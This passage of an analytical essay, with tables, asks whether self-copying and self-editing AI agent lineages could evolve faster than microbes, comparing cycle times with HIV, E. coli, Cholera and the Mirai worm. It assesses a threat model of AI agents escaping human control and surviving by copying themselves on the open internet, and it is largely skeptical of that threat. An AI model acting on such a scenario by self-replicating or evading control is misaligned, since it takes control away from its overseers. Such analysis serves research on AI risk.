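| Computer worms | An infected machine infects another | 12 seconds (Slammer) to 1.8 hours (Mirai) | About 7 hours (Mirai after it levelled off) | None | Good for early growth; the 7 hours uses another worm's infection times |
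| Mirai: revision | Its authors release a major new feature | No separate figure | 2 to 8 weeks | A new ability, such as another way to infect devices | Fair, but only one family |

No single column ranks these replicators by how fast they evolve. Slammer copied itself faster than anything else in the table but passed on no changes, so its rate of evolution was zero both per generation and per unit of time.

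The rate of change along one line of descent is the number of events per day multiplied by the change per event. *E. coli* in the gut gains one mutation about every year and a half. HIV gains one every four or five days, before selection removes the harmful ones. An agent that tests edits in eight-hour cycles and keeps one in ten gains one edit about every three days. By this count, the agent would change slightly faster than HIV and more than 100 times faster than *E. coli*. But a mutation usually changes one letter of a genome, while an edit can replace a whole program, so the counts don't measure equal amounts of change.

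### Would AI lineages evolve faster than microbes?

In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of *Evolvable AI*, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". The reason given is that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a helpful random mutation. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) agrees that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking, but disputes that AI is about to escape human control.

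The claim that AI lineages would evolve faster than microbes needs three premises:

1. Agents complete a cycle of change in less time than microbes take to reproduce.
2. The changes are often useful.
3. Selection reliably keeps the useful changes and removes the others.

The premise that cycles are short is the easiest to check against the table. It fails for copying, because the central estimate of three days per copy is about five times the generation time of *E. coli* in the wild and longer than that of HIV. It holds more often for changes that agents make to themselves, since an eight-hour editing cycle is shorter than a generation of *E. coli* or HIV, but not of *Vibrio cholerae*.

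Agents' clearest advantage over organisms is in producing useful variation. Mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, while an agent can read its error messages and fix the fault. GPT-5.5 improved a model in about one training round in five, and even ELITE's untested edits raised its score overall.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled how much this kind of direction can shorten adaptation. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and the environment lets only one of them produce offspring in each generation. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of individuals choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds. The environment then shifts, raising the best share for one action from 40% to 60%. At that point, one individual in 10,000 already has the new behaviour and the rest have the old.

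If individuals cannot change, the population recovers only as the rare lineage spreads. That lineage has an advantage of 0.081 per generation, so by the formula above it needs about 114 generations to reach half of the population. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the population took 145 generations to recover 99% of its lost growth. If individuals also learned, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the result on, recovery took 22 generations. If each generation also tried one new variant that closed up to half of the gap, recovery took 6.2 generations.

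Multiplying these numbers by times from the table turns them into days:

| Lineage | Generations or cycles | Length of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Vibrio cholerae*, selection alone | 145 | 1.1 hours | 7 days |
| *E. coli*, selection alone | 145 | 15 hours | 91 days |
| Agents, selection alone | 145 | 3 days | 435 days |
| Agents, directed edits with quick tests | 6.2 | 8 hours | 2 days |
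| Agents, directed edits with month-long tests | 6.2 | 30 days | 186 days |

Agents that direct their own changes always need the fewest cycles, but whether they are fastest in days depends on how long a test takes. The model's assumption that every variant moves in the right direction also favors them. If only one cycle in five brought progress, as in GPT-5.5's training rounds, the two-day figure would rise to about ten days and the 186-day figure to about two and a half years.

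Testing more variants per generation can make adaptation take fewer generations but more time. In Lo and Zhao's model, it always reduces the number of generations needed, from 6.2 with one variant to 3.9 with ten. But if learning takes a day and each test adds another, with the tests run one after another, adaptation takes about 12 days with one variant per generation and 43 with ten. Learning without testing any variants takes 22 days, so testing ten is the slowest of the three.

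Testing mutations in microbes takes almost no extra work, because selection acts on reproduction and each cell that divides has shown that it can reproduce. Many millions of cells can be tested this way at once. In one patient, HIV infects about 100 million cells each day, which at 0.4 mutations per infected cell gives around 40 million new mutations. Ten thousand agents that each adopted an edit every three days would make about 3,300 changes a day. Designed edits that are much better targeted than random mutations may make up for this difference, but nobody has measured by how much.

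Small populations also make selection less reliable. As a rough rule, chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage per generation is smaller than one divided by the population size. In a lineage of 1,000 agents, an edit that improved copying by less than about 0.1% per generation would spread or disappear mostly by chance. Selection can act on much smaller advantages in a large bacterial population, although the population's effective size shrinks when only a few cells survive to start the next one.

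An agent's own test may also select for the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao gave the evaluator a mistaken target and found that searching harder only brings the agents to that target sooner. Suppose the target is 55% when the best share is 60%. The agents quickly recover about 94% of their lost growth. But the advantage of the few that already have the right behaviour drops from 0.081 to 0.005 per generation, so natural selection would need about 1,800 generations, or 15 years at three days per copy, to bring them to half the population.

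The claim is therefore plausible for skills that an agent can test in hours, such as fixing code or installing software on a familiar kind of machine. But natural selection would act on the ability to survive and keep copying on the open internet. Agents would lose most of their speed advantage there, because testing that ability would take them weeks, while a population of bacteria tests its own ability to survive and reproduce every time it divides.
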